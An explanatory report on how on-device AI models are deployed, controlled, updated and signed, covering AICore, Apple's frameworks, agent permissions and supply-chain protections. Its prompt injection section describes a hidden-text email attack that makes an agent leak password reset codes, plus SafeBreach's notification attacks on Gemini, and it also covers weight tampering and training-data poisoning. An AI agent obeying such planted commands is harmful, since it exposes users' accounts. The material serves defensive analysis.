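# Safety governance and updating of on-device AI models

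## AI models that run on phones and computers

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own phone, computer or other device, not on a server. Such models summarise notifications, suggest replies, transcribe speech, translate and flag likely scams, and many of these features work without a network connection. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers produced by training, and its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. Engineers also call the weights parameters and measure a model's size by counting them. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

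Safety governance of these models covers how companies choose which version runs, limit what it does, fix it and learn of its failures. When a model runs on a server, its operator controls all of this, but on a device several parties share control, including the device's owner. How much an operating system component can still guarantee about a local model therefore depends on what the device stores, how the model got there and who can access it.

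### From a request to an answer

The weights take up most of the space an on-device model needs. The other files include a description of the architecture and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers and back. A program called a runtime loads these files and carries out the calculations. Many installations also include adapters, which are small sets of added weights that specialise the model for one task, and filters, which are separate checks that can block an input or an output.

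Suppose a user selects a page of notes and taps "summarise". The app adds an instruction to the text and passes both to the software that hosts the model. If the model comes with the operating system, the host is a system service, such as AICore on Android, which also controls which apps may call the model. A filter may check the text first. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The models that Apple (2025) described have a vocabulary of 150,000 entries. The runtime looks up a list of values for each token and uses the main processor, the graphics processor or a dedicated AI chip to multiply these values by the weights in the model's layers. This gives every entry in the vocabulary a score. The runtime uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for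 the next. The tokenizer turns the result back into words, which a filter may also check, and the app displays them.

On a current phone, a small model can summarize a page of text in a few seconds. Google reports in *Gemma 4* that its small open model Gemma 4 E2B reads 3,808 tokens per second and writes 52 on the graphics processor of a Samsung S26 Ultra. At those rates, it takes about a quarter of a second to read a 1,000-token page and about two seconds to write a 100-token summary. On the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, the same model writes 8 tokens per second.

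### Fitting the weights onto a device

A model's storage in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 3 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 6 GB. Quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, reduces this to 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.75 GB at 2 bits. It also makes the weights less precise, because it rounds each one to the nearest available value. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, 4 bits can represent 16, and 2 bits can represent four.

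Actual files are larger than multiplying the number of parameters by the main bit width would predict. Apple's 2025 model has about 3 billion parameters and stores most of them at 2 bits, but the table that holds the values for each token needs 4, and the component that processes images adds 300 million parameters. To limit the loss of quality, Apple simulated the rounding during training, which is called quantisation-aware training, and then trained adapters to recover some of what was lost. The compressed model still scored about 4.6% lower on a multilingual mathematics test, though it scored 1.5% higher on a broad knowledge test. Neither test measures whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before compression, so that must be tested separately.

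In 2026 Apple introduced two on-device models built with Google: AFM 3 Core, which still has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model would take up 40 GB. The device keeps the whole model in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, copying the parts each request needs into working memory. Apple did not state the number of bits per weight in its announcement, but it asks for up to 14 GB of storage on its most capable devices. If the whole model fits in that space, its weights average at most 5.6 bits each.

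MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the startup PrismML had compressed Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters, enough to run on an iPhone 17 Pro with every parameter active. The claim comes from press coverage of talks between PrismML and Apple, so it is weaker evidence than a published measurement.

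Adapters are much smaller than the models they modify. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps a large matrix of weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which has about 4.2 million weights, a rank-32 adapter uses one 2,048 by 32 matrix and one 32 by 2,048 matrix. Together they hold 131,072 weights, about 3% of the original. One base model can therefore serve many tasks, each with its own adapter. But an adapter works only with the version of the base model it was trained for, and Apple tells developers to retrain their adapters for every new version.

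### Three routes onto the device

The first way models reach a device is through the operating system. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, comes to eligible devices with the 27.0 releases of iOS, macOS and Apple's other operating systems. Apple says it takes up to 14 GB or up to 8 GB of storage, depending on the device. The operating system also includes many much smaller models that few users know about. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) counted 320 model files on a virtual test device running iOS 26.1, including models that sort text messages, manage power and analyse sounds.

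A browser or app can also download its own model. Chrome does this with Gemini Nano, Google's small model for devices, and Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes the process. The download usually starts when a web page first calls one of the browser's AI functions. Chrome briefly tests the graphics processor and, depending on the result, downloads a larger variant (for example, 4 billion parameters) or a smaller one (2 billion). Some machines run the model on the main processor instead, and those that don't meet the requirements get no model.

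In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff objected that Chrome installs an AI model's weights without asking the user. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding the file, which is over 4 GB, in a normally hidden folder on a Mac and confirms that Chrome shows no prompt. Google replied that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024 and that important security functions depend on it.

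The third route is for the user to install open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download and run. Gemma 4 E2B, for example, is a 2.58 GB file under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits use, modification and redistribution. A user can download it with a one-line command on a computer or through AI Edge Gallery, a Google app in the official app stores. Android Authority recommends this version for mid-range phones, where the larger E4B would run more slowly.

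Open weights can also reach users inside an app. Android Authority's *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (2026) reports that Google has prepared a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the AI processor in its Pixel phones so that developers can build on it. An operating system's service can check, update or withdraw a model that it stores and runs itself. It doesn't have the same control over a model in an app that brings its own weights and runtime, because the operating system treats that app as an ordinary program.

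### What changes when a model leaves the server

With a cloud model, the phone collects the input and sends it to the provider's computers, which hold the weights and run the model, and then displays the result. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on attacks and defences for mobile AI, lists better privacy, shorter delays and offline use as benefits of moving the model to the device. The move also deprives the maker of three powers that a server operator has.

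Once a model runs on the user's device, the company that supplies it can no longer see each request. Google promises in *About Android AICore* that personal data in tasks such as summarising notes never goes to the cloud. That is the main attraction for users, but it also means Google has no central log in which someone could notice a thousand people trying the same misuse, or the same wrong answer appearing on every phone of one type.

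The maker also cannot replace every copy at once. In May 2026, Google's lists showed version 2 of Gemini Nano on the Pixel 9 series and the Xiaomi 17 Ultra, and version 3 on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 series (Droid Life, *Gemini Intelligence on Your Pixel or Galaxy Phone Looking Doubtful*, 2026). By late August, version 4 had arrived on the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's newest folding phones (Li, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, 2026). Some phones may have older versions because their hardware cannot run newer ones. Google had not explained the limits when Android Authority published *Gemini Intelligence exposes the problem with Google’s 7-year Pixel promise*, and owners could not move their phones to a newer version themselves. A server operator can retire a faulty model for all its customers in an afternoon, but a fault common to several Gemini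 Nano versions would need a repair for each, and a phone that stayed offline would keep the fault. Publishers of open weights cannot recall them, because a downloaded file keeps working whatever the publisher does.

The weights are the hardest part of an on-device model to keep secret. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and fragments from Apple devices and from firmware that Apple distributes publicly, and found readable parameters in 368. Their count depends partly on a statistical test of whether a file looks like plain numbers, and 43 of the 281 weight files that passed did so only on samples in which every value was the same. The study also covers task-specific models such as spam filters, so it does not show that Apple's large language model is as easy to read. Encryption can make weights harder to extract, but a device owned by the user still has to decrypt them to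 run the model.

### Who holds some control

As many as six parties share control over a local model. The model maker trains the weights and decides what to release. The operating-system vendor runs the system service and sets the conditions under which devices and apps may use it. The device maker picks the chip and memory, and on Android its choices affect which features a phone gets. The app developer writes the instructions that surround the user's text, may add an adapter, and can ship a different model instead of using the system's. The owner has physical possession of the device. In a company or school, an administrator can forbid a feature across a fleet of machines; when a policy disables Gemini Nano in Chrome, the browser deletes the model.

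These roles often overlap. Apple makes the models, operating systems and devices for its own products, though it built its current models with Google. On a Samsung phone, Google supplies Gemini Nano and Android, and Samsung supplies the hardware. When an independent developer puts Gemma 4 into an app, Google's involvement may end once the developer has downloaded the model.

Device owners may not have a convenient way to control the AI models on their devices. macOS 27 has no single switch for Apple Intelligence, and the models stay on the disk after a user turns the features off. Help Net Security's *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models* (2026) describes a free tool that deletes about 12 GB of them. The tool installs a configuration profile, as administrators do, with Apple's own restriction keys, and it blocks later downloads by redirecting them to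 the Mac itself. Other apps that rely on Apple's on-device model then lose access to it, which limits what their developers can offer.

### Three kinds of adversary

Any of these parties, or an outsider, may try to make a model misbehave or take something from it. Huang and colleagues distinguish three types of adversary by what each controls.

An input-level adversary controls the data that goes into the model but does not alter the model file or the device. The adversary wants an input that looks normal to produce a wrong or chosen output. Huang and colleagues consider this the less practical kind of attack on a phone, because the user ordinarily decides what the model receives. That holds for an app that analyses photographs the user takes, but much less for a model that reads incoming messages, since any stranger can send one. Agyemang and colleagues rank the remote sender as the least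 capable adversary and the most important one for features such as spam filtering. In their tests, invisible zero-width characters changed the label that Apple's filter for Indian English gave to 13 of 20 text messages.

A model-level adversary has access to the model file and needs no control over the input. This attacker either copies the weights for use elsewhere or alters them so that the model misbehaves on ordinary inputs. Huang and colleagues find that this approach is often more practical, because anyone can install an app on their own phone and take it apart. What they learn also applies to other devices. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 iPad models in one format with the iPhone versions, and all were identical byte for byte. Altering the copy on someone else's device is harder. The same team shifted a system model's output on 7 of 8 test inputs by changing 16 bytes in a weight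 file, but they did this on a virtual device whose built-in protections they had already broken.

An execution-level adversary watches or interferes with the model while it runs. Encrypting the stored file does not stop this attack, because the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, and researchers have repeatedly copied them from memory. Other methods infer a model's structure from the device's power use or from traces in the processor's cache. The adversary can also target the user's data, which passes through the same memory. An attacker who wants only the weights can buy a phone and work on it indefinitely. Stealing another person's prompts is harder, because the attacker must access that person's phone while the model is running and get past any hardware isolation.

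## The system service between apps and the model

On Android, apps that use Gemini Nano send every request through the AICore system service instead of opening the model's files themselves. This lets Google enforce rules even on requests it never sees. Some rules limit how apps can use the model, and others limit where AICore can send the data it reads. Apple also puts a developer framework between apps and its on-device model, but on both platforms an app can include its own model.

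### From an app's call to the answer

Developers reach AICore through ML Kit, Google's library of machine-learning functions for apps. Some functions do a single task, such as proofreading, while the Prompt API accepts any written instruction, with or without an image. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* mentions no approval step for individual apps, but Google attaches extra terms of service and holds developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps.

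Before a travel app uses the model to pick out the dates in a hotel confirmation, it checks whether the model is ready. Google's *Get started with Prompt API* lists four possible statuses: available, downloading, downloadable and unavailable. "Unavailable" can mean that the phone doesn't support Gemini Nano, or only that AICore hasn't yet fetched its latest configuration from Google's servers, which can take a few hours on a new phone. If the model is downloadable, the app can have AICore download it. All apps share one copy, so later apps needn't wait for another download.

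The app then sends its instruction and the text of the confirmation. The input must stay under 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 English words, and Google advises against tasks that need more than 256 tokens of output. AICore filters the input, loads the settings and any adapter for the requested feature, runs the model and filters the output. The app receives the answer either whole or in pieces as the model generates it.

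If something goes wrong, the app gets an error code. In September 2025, Google explained one of these codes only as meaning that a request "doesn't pass certain policy check". The code doesn't identify which rule the text broke.

The Prompt API doesn't work on phones with an unlocked bootloader. The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system, and unlocking it lets an owner install a modified version of Android. Such a version might not enforce the restrictions that AICore relies on.

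### Quotas and the foreground rule

AICore limits how much each app can use the model. An app that makes too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error, and Google suggests waiting longer before each retry. A second quota covers a longer period, such as a day. Google gives no figures for either quota in its overview.

The quotas seem to exist mainly to save power, since the error for the longer quota refers to battery use. *Gemini Nano on device* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), a talk by two Google employees, gives a similar account. Because AICore runs the model for every app, it can queue their requests and work out how much battery each app is using. The quotas also slow down an app that tries to mass-produce spam or to copy the model's behaviour by questioning it thousands of times. But the service on each phone can count only the requests made on that phone, so someone with a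 hundred phones can make a hundred times as many.

An app can call Gemini Nano only while the app is in the foreground, which normally means the user has it open on the screen. Google blocks calls from the background, including from a foreground service, the Android component that lets an app keep working behind a visible notification. In the talk, Gaymond described developers processing batches of data overnight while the phone charged, but the ML Kit interface that Google documented in summer 2026 doesn't allow this. Android's own features can still use the model in the background, for example to detect scam messages.

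### Private Compute Core

AICore follows the rules of Private Compute Core, an isolated environment that Google introduced with Android 12 in 2021. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), which the project's engineers wrote before AICore existed, explains the design. Its main example is Android System Intelligence, a Google package that runs features such as Live Caption and Smart Reply.

Features like these need broad access to personal data. The package's permissions cover text messages, contacts, the call log, location, the microphone and the camera. But it doesn't have Android's INTERNET permission, which an app needs to open its own network connections. The engineers considered the broad access acceptable because the software can't freely pass the data on.

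Software without network access could still pass the data to an app with network access. To prevent this, Android gives the package an allow-list of the only other packages it may communicate with outside Android's public interfaces. The restriction works in both directions and blocks direct connections to a service, requests to another app's database and broadcast messages. The paper's list for Android System Intelligence has seven entries, including the components for contacts, telephony, Bluetooth and drawing the system's interface.

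AICore has an allow-list too, which Google calls restricted package binding. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, the list contains only specific system packages and can change only through a full Android update. Google can update the AICore app separately, and a new version could change much of how AICore behaves, but it couldn't add a package to the list. Malicious code that an attacker slipped into an AICore update would still be subject to the restrictions of the installed operating system.

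The travel app isn't a system package, yet it can use Gemini Nano. Google doesn't explain this in its description of AICore, but the 2022 design offers a likely explanation. When a feature in Private Compute Core serves ordinary apps through a public interface, Android relays the calls itself. Android can then limit how often an app calls and what data the app gets back, even after the feature is updated. If AICore works the same way, the allow-list controls which parts of the system AICore can exchange data with directly, and any app can still send it a prompt through ML Kit.

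AICore needs the internet for some things, above all for downloading models. These requests go through Private Compute Services, a separate app whose source code Google publishes. In 2022 this app supported three kinds of network access:

- It could download models from a fixed set that was the same for all users.
- It could fetch an item from an online database without revealing to the server which item it was.
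- It could send results that the phone had computed, in a form that let the server see only totals across many phones.

Outside experts can read the code of Private Compute Services to see what it can send. Anyone can also connect a phone to a computer and use Android's debugging tool to check a package's permissions, including whether it has the INTERNET permission. The features can be closed source, so outsiders can check how data leaves them more easily than how they process it. Reading the published code also doesn't prove that a particular phone runs it.

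Google publishes requirements that a device must meet to count as compatible with Android. For Android 12, Google only "strongly recommended" that services with access to screen content do without the INTERNET permission, but it required this of packages with certain system roles. Android System Intelligence has such a role on Pixel phones. Many companies now sell phones with Gemini Nano, so it matters whether a protection is required of all of them or is Google's choice for its own devices.

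### What happens to the text

AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of the input or output afterwards. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, add that it processes requests from only one app at a time. This reduces the risk of one app's data leaking to another.

A keyboard that suggests replies, for example, would have to read the conversation to produce the suggestions itself. With Private Compute Core, isolated code reads the conversation and calls Gemini Nano for the keyboard.

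Android still has to show the suggestions without revealing them to the keyboard. In the 2022 version of Smart Reply, the isolated code draws them inside the keyboard's window. The keyboard can't read them, but it can find out how many there are. If the list kept shrinking to match what the user typed, a malicious keyboard could use the changing count to guess the hidden words, so the feature stops narrowing the list after a series of keystrokes.

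App developers, administrators and users can keep content away from these features altogether. In the 2022 design, an app's developer can mark a screen as secure, which stops Android from capturing it for Smart Reply. An administrator can disable screen capture on a company's phones, and users can turn off the "Personalize using app data" setting.

None of this protects text from the app that wrote the prompt. The travel app already has the hotel confirmation, and it can store the model's answer or send it to its developer's server. According to the published account of Muntenescu and Gaymond's talk, the promise to keep no record covers AICore but not the app that calls it. Google also offers developers a hybrid option that uses Gemini Nano on phones that have it and a cloud model on those that don't, so whether the same app feature keeps a user's text on the phone can depend on which phone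 they have.

### Apple's Foundation Models framework

Apple lets developers use its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. The model can handle about as much text as Google's. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* gives a context window of 4,096 tokens in February 2026, shared by the prompt and the response. In March, Apple released a kit for calling the model from Python, so short scripts and experiments can use the model, not only finished iPhone apps.

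The framework also checks content. In February 2026, Apple changed its guardrails to block fewer harmless requests. In June, it introduced separate error types for its own on-device model, for language models in general, and for the session in which an app uses them. Developers can now distinguish a failure in Apple's model from one in the surrounding software.

Apple's model can also use tools, which are functions it can call while working on an answer. A tool can give the model more information or let it change something outside the conversation. Apple supplies tools of the first kind that read text and barcodes in images. Since June, developers have been able to control how the model uses tools in each request.

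### Models that act in other apps

A model that only writes text can mislead its user, but an agent, which is software that lets a model take actions, can also send an email or spend money. Google (2026) announced in February that it was preparing Android for agents that work across apps. One way for agents to do this is AppFunctions, which lets an app's developer offer them particular actions. The other is UI automation, which operates the app's ordinary screens for the user and, according to InfoQ (2026), needs no extra code from the developer.

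Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how an agent finds and uses an app's functions. The developer marks a function, such as "create note", in the app's code and describes what it does and what information it needs. Google's library turns these descriptions into a file, and Android adds them to an index. When the user asks for something, the agent searches the index, picks a function, fills in the details and asks Android to run it. Google compares AppFunctions to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools that usually run on servers.

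In one of Google's examples, the user asks an agent to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent runs the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients from the message it gets back, and passes them to the shopping app's "add items" function. Both functions run on the phone. The model that chose them may run on the phone or on a server.

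An agent needs Android's permission to run another app's functions, and that permission may not be enough. *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (MingWei, 2025) changed Android's source code so that a caller must also be a valid agent to see the functions in the index. The name of the setting that controls this change refers to an allow-list of agents. So Google restricts acting in other apps much more than asking Gemini Nano for text. The app that offers a function can also switch it off.

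While using an agent, users can also decide about its access through a control described in Google's *AppFunctionManager*. Android applies this control fully only when an app declares support for it. Otherwise, the agent gets "always allow" access by default, and users have to find the setting to restrict or block it. Google says a future version of Android will ignore the app's declaration, but it hasn't said what the default will be then.

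Google has separate rules for its own assistant, Gemini. *Android's Agentic Future*, which Google published in May 2026, says that Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to and can work only in apps the user has allowed. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before it buys anything. While Gemini works, the user can watch each step, and a notification they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen. InfoQ adds that the user can take over manually.

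Google's only example of an action that needs confirmation is a purchase. Sending a message to the wrong person or sharing a private document can do as much harm as an unwanted purchase, and may be harder to undo.

### Prompt injection

Agents need these checks because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads. Both reach the model in a single sequence of tokens. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes commands into that text, hoping the model will follow them. The attack is indirect if the commands arrive in content the agent reads while working, such as an email or web page.

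The noodle recipe example shows why permissions alone don't stop this. Suppose an attacker sends the user an email with "Lisa noodle recipe" in the subject line. Below the ingredients, the attacker has added white text on a white background telling the agent to search for recent password reset codes and add them to the shopping list too. If the agent complies and the list is shared with the attacker, the attacker can read the codes.

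Every call in this attack looks legitimate to Android. The agent has permission, both functions are switched on, and the user's own request required the same two. Nothing in the second search shows that an email prompted it. The agent doesn't buy anything, so a purchase confirmation wouldn't appear. A narrower permission might help, such as one that let the agent read a single message but not search the whole mailbox. A confirmation that showed the user the exact items before the agent added them might also help.

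eWeek's *WhatsApp Messages on Android Expose New Gemini AI Security Risk* reports that researchers at the security company SafeBreach have carried out attacks of this kind. The researchers got past Google's existing defences and made Gemini on Android follow an attacker's commands without alerting the user. The commands arrived in notifications, so an attacker could deliver them through any app whose notifications Gemini read. Removing Gemini's access to tools wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because the researchers could also make it show the user fake system messages.

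The researchers targeted Google's assistant, so their result doesn't measure how easily an attacker could mislead Gemini Nano. But the weakness comes from mixing instructions with untrusted text, and moving the model onto the phone doesn't change that. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a top priority for security experts, who expect it to become a main way of attacking agents.

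### Which controls have shipped

AppFunctions and UI automation began as an early beta on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series. By May 2026, Google was privately testing the connection between AppFunctions and Gemini with selected partners. Google's *Android 17 is Here* announced an expanded version of AppFunctions in June. Google describes the system as experimental and has given only a limited number of apps and agents full access, so a developer who adds functions to an app can't assume that agents will be able to use them.

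The May statement mixes controls that existed with ones Google still had to deliver. Google described the notification and the progress view as working features. It promised that "later this year" users would be able to choose which apps Gemini may automate, and that Android's privacy dashboard would soon show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. Google was still building new prompt-injection defences into Android.

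Some of this arrived with Android 17 QPR2, a quarterly update. In August, Android Authority found an "Agents" page in the privacy settings of a test version. Google described it as a page for agents that can read information or act in apps, but it didn't list any yet. The finished update began to reach Pixel phones on 10 November 2026, according to Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*. The update includes an agents dashboard and a log in which users can see what data some Private Compute Core features have accessed. Mint doesn't report whether the dashboard has the promised 24-hour history, and doesn't mention the defences against prompt injection.

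The control over "always allow" access probably came with the same update, though Google doesn't name the update when describing the control. Google lists the control as new in version 37.2 of Android's developer tools, and Google (2026) says in its release notes that Android 17 QPR2 includes a minor release of those tools.

### When an app brings its own model

Developers who don't want to use Gemini Nano can put another model in their app and run it with LiteRT-LM, a Google runtime for custom models. They then have to test the model on each type of phone, which Google does for the models in AICore. They also lose AICore's checks. Android's other checks still apply, because Android enforces them on the app whatever model it uses.

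| Check | Gemini Nano through AICore | Model inside the app |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on requests | AICore sets a quota for each app | No AICore quota |
| Use in the background | AICore blocks it | AICore's block doesn't apply |
| Filters on input and output | Google supplies them | The developer has to add them |
| Record of prompts and answers | AICore keeps none, but the app can | The developer decides |
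| Internet access | AICore has no direct access, but the app may | The app may have access |
| Unlocked bootloader | The Prompt API doesn't support it | AICore's restriction doesn't apply |
| Access to the camera, contacts and similar data | The app needs Android's permission | The app needs Android's permission |
| Running other apps' functions | The app needs Android's permission to act as an agent | The app needs Android's permission to act as an agent |

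A model inside an app can take actions too. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) describes a demonstration with FunctionGemma, a Google model with only 270 million parameters. It works offline, turning spoken or written commands such as "Turn on the flashlight" into calls to a system tool or another app. It generates 142 tokens per second on the main processor of a Pixel 7 Pro. The oldest Pixel phones on Google's July 2026 list for the Prompt API are from the Pixel 9 series, so an older phone that can't use Gemini Nano through that API can still run a model that acts on the user's commands.

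FunctionGemma often acts through an intent, Android's standard way for one app to ask another to do something. Intents long predate language models on phones, and Zheng and colleagues mention no extra check for an intent that a model has chosen. The app's ordinary permissions limit what the model can do. If a user has allowed an app to change the calendar, a model inside that app can change it too, even when it has misunderstood a command or followed one hidden in a message.

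Since June 2026, apps have been able to replace Apple's model with others that run on the device or on a server, while still using the Foundation Models framework. They do this through Apple's LanguageModel protocol, a common set of functions that any model can support. Apple points developers to two ready-made connections for on-device models and offers a larger model of its own on its Private Cloud Compute servers. An app that uses the framework may therefore be running Apple's local model, someone else's local model or no local model.

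Apple doesn't state in its list of changes whether its guardrails apply to these other models. It mentions guardrails only for SystemLanguageModel, its own on-device model, which also has its own error type. This suggests that the guardrails belong to Apple's model rather than to the whole framework. A developer who switches to another model should assume that its input and output are unfiltered until tests show otherwise.

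## The supply chain from training to the device

Several organisations may have changed a model's files by the time a phone loads it, and the operating system gets only the final version. It can use a digital signature to check who approved the files and whether anyone has changed them since, but the signature doesn't show how the model will behave.

### Who can change a model on the way

Suppose a laboratory releases a small open model and a developer puts it in a note-taking app. The laboratory first collects text and trains the base weights on it. Anyone whose writing ends up in the training data can try to influence the model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) cites successful attacks of this kind on every stage of training, including the last, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

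Insiders can interfere with training too. Mihai Maruseac leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In the July 2026 episode of its podcast, *What's in the SOSS?*, he mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through. Training restarted from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model.

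Another company may then fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose). Next, someone converts it to a format that a phone's runtime can read, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT or .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML, and quantises it. Volunteers often do this for open models. Egashira and colleagues counted over 70,000 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, that had been quantised with one family of methods for GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers.

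| Step | Who could alter the model | Record that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Authors of the source texts, or staff who edit the dataset | Signed list of the data and its sources |
| Base weights | Staff or intruders with access to the training system | Hashes of the checkpoints, and a signature made when training ends |
| Fine-tuning | The company or person who fine-tunes | Signed statement naming the base model and the new data |
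| Conversion | The person who converts, or the maker of the conversion tool | Signed statement linking the old files to the new ones |
| Quantisation | The publisher or a volunteer | Signed statement naming the original model and the method |
| Packaging | The developer who adds the tokenizer, settings and scripts | Signed manifest of every file |
| Hosting | The repository's staff, an intruder, or someone who uploads a copy under a similar name | The original publisher's signature |
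| Installation | Anyone who controls the download server | Signed update information with a version number and expiry date |

Most of these records can show whether a file has changed since it was signed, but not whether it was harmless at that point. A dataset that already contained poisoned text when the laboratory signed it will pass every later check against these records.

The laboratory's signature no longer matches once someone converts or quantises the model, because the new file contains different bytes. Whoever makes the change has to sign the new file and state which model they started from. Without that statement, users can verify who signed the file but can't trace it back to the laboratory.

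### How signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open specification for signing models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, it covers all of a model's files with a single signature:

1. The signing program computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method it has 64 characters, whether the file holds gigabytes of weights or one page of settings, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash.
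2. The program lists every file and its hash in a manifest. An attacker then can't keep the real weights and replace the tokenizer unnoticed.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

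The last step would detect the 16-byte change that Agyemang and colleagues made to one of Apple's weight files, but only if the device performs that step each time it loads the model. An attacker who has already broken the system's protections may be able to switch the step off.

The recipient also has to know whose signature to expect, since an attacker can sign a malicious model too. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users of the company's model catalogue to download its certificate, which contains the public key, and check a model's signature against it. The certificate comes from the catalogue's website, so an intruder who controlled that site could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Only users with an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

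Publishers must keep their private keys secret, often for years. Sigstore, a free signing service that OpenSSF recommends, removes this need. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the training system proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Recipients can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because Sigstore records the signing in a public transparency log and supplies proof of the entry.

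A transparency log is a public list that Sigstore can only add to. Suppose an employee signs a malicious model in the company's name. The signature is valid, but the log now contains an unplanned release that the employee can't remove. The log doesn't block the signature, and the company discovers the release only if someone is watching for new entries. Sigstore's claim that this prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong.

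### Who signs and who checks

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 and the OMS specification in June. Version 1.1 of the software, released in October, added support for keys stored on security devices. In May 2026, a software archive's copy of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the software "alpha", meaning an early version. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon.

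Version 2 is planned to let a publisher attach further signed statements to models that pass between many parties, for example that one model is a quantised copy of another or that a model achieved a certain test score. The current format would need a separate file for each statement, and Maruseac expects a long chain of changes to produce tens of them. The working group has proposed a single file with one line per statement, but it still has to work out how to handle someone deleting a line.

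Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) names IBM and Cohere as other adopters. Google's model repository, Kaggle, tried a design that automatically signs a model with the uploader's identity during upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says this would let users distinguish Meta's own models from those posted by an impostor. The signature protects a model only from the upload onwards, so if an intruder had already altered the weights on the developer's computer, Kaggle would sign the altered version.

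Fewer tools check signatures. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch, a widely used software library for training and running models, will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. He also lists Ollama, a program that downloads a model the first time a user runs it, as a tool that volunteers could still add signing to. Until these tools check signatures, people who install open weights on their own computers have to run the check themselves or trust the repository.

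### Protection against old versions

A signature on an old model stays valid, which makes rollback attacks possible. If version 2 has a dangerous flaw that version 3 repairs, an attacker who controls the download server can offer version 2 again, and its signature will pass. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for software update systems, prevents this by adding signed information about which files are current.

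TUF's *Roles and metadata* divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role lists the keys that each of the other roles may use and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role lists the hash and size of every file that devices may download.
- The snapshot role records which versions of those lists belong together.
- The timestamp role identifies the current snapshot and signs again at short intervals.

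A device that uses TUF rejects any of this information that is older than what it has already accepted, so the attacker can't bring back version 2. The attacker can still try to hide version 3 by repeatedly sending the information the device already has, which is known in TUF as a freeze attack. This information has an expiry date, so the device can soon detect that something is wrong, but it can't get version 3 while the attacker blocks it.

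TUF's snapshot lets a device reject a combination of files that the publisher never offered. Each adapter fits only one version of its base model, so without this check an attacker could break a feature by combining a new adapter with an old base model, even if both files have valid signatures.

Using separate keys limits the damage if one is stolen. The timestamp key has to stay on an internet-connected server because it signs so often. Someone who stole it could hide new releases for a while but couldn't approve a new model, which requires the targets keys. The publisher can keep the other keys offline and require several people to sign before a change to the root takes effect. TUF's *Security* treats key theft as something to plan for and calls for a fast way to replace a stolen key.

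Expiry dates require the publisher to keep signing even when nothing has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The dates also don't by themselves stop an installed model from running on a phone that stays offline.

A vendor using TUF can still return to an older model to fix a problem by signing new metadata that has a higher version number and lists the old weights.

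### Files that run code when they load

Some model files can do harm as soon as they are loaded, before anyone uses the model. ReversingLabs explains that PyTorch's traditional format is essentially a compressed pickle file. Pickle is Python's standard way of saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. Loading an untrusted pickle file therefore carries the same risk as running an untrusted program.

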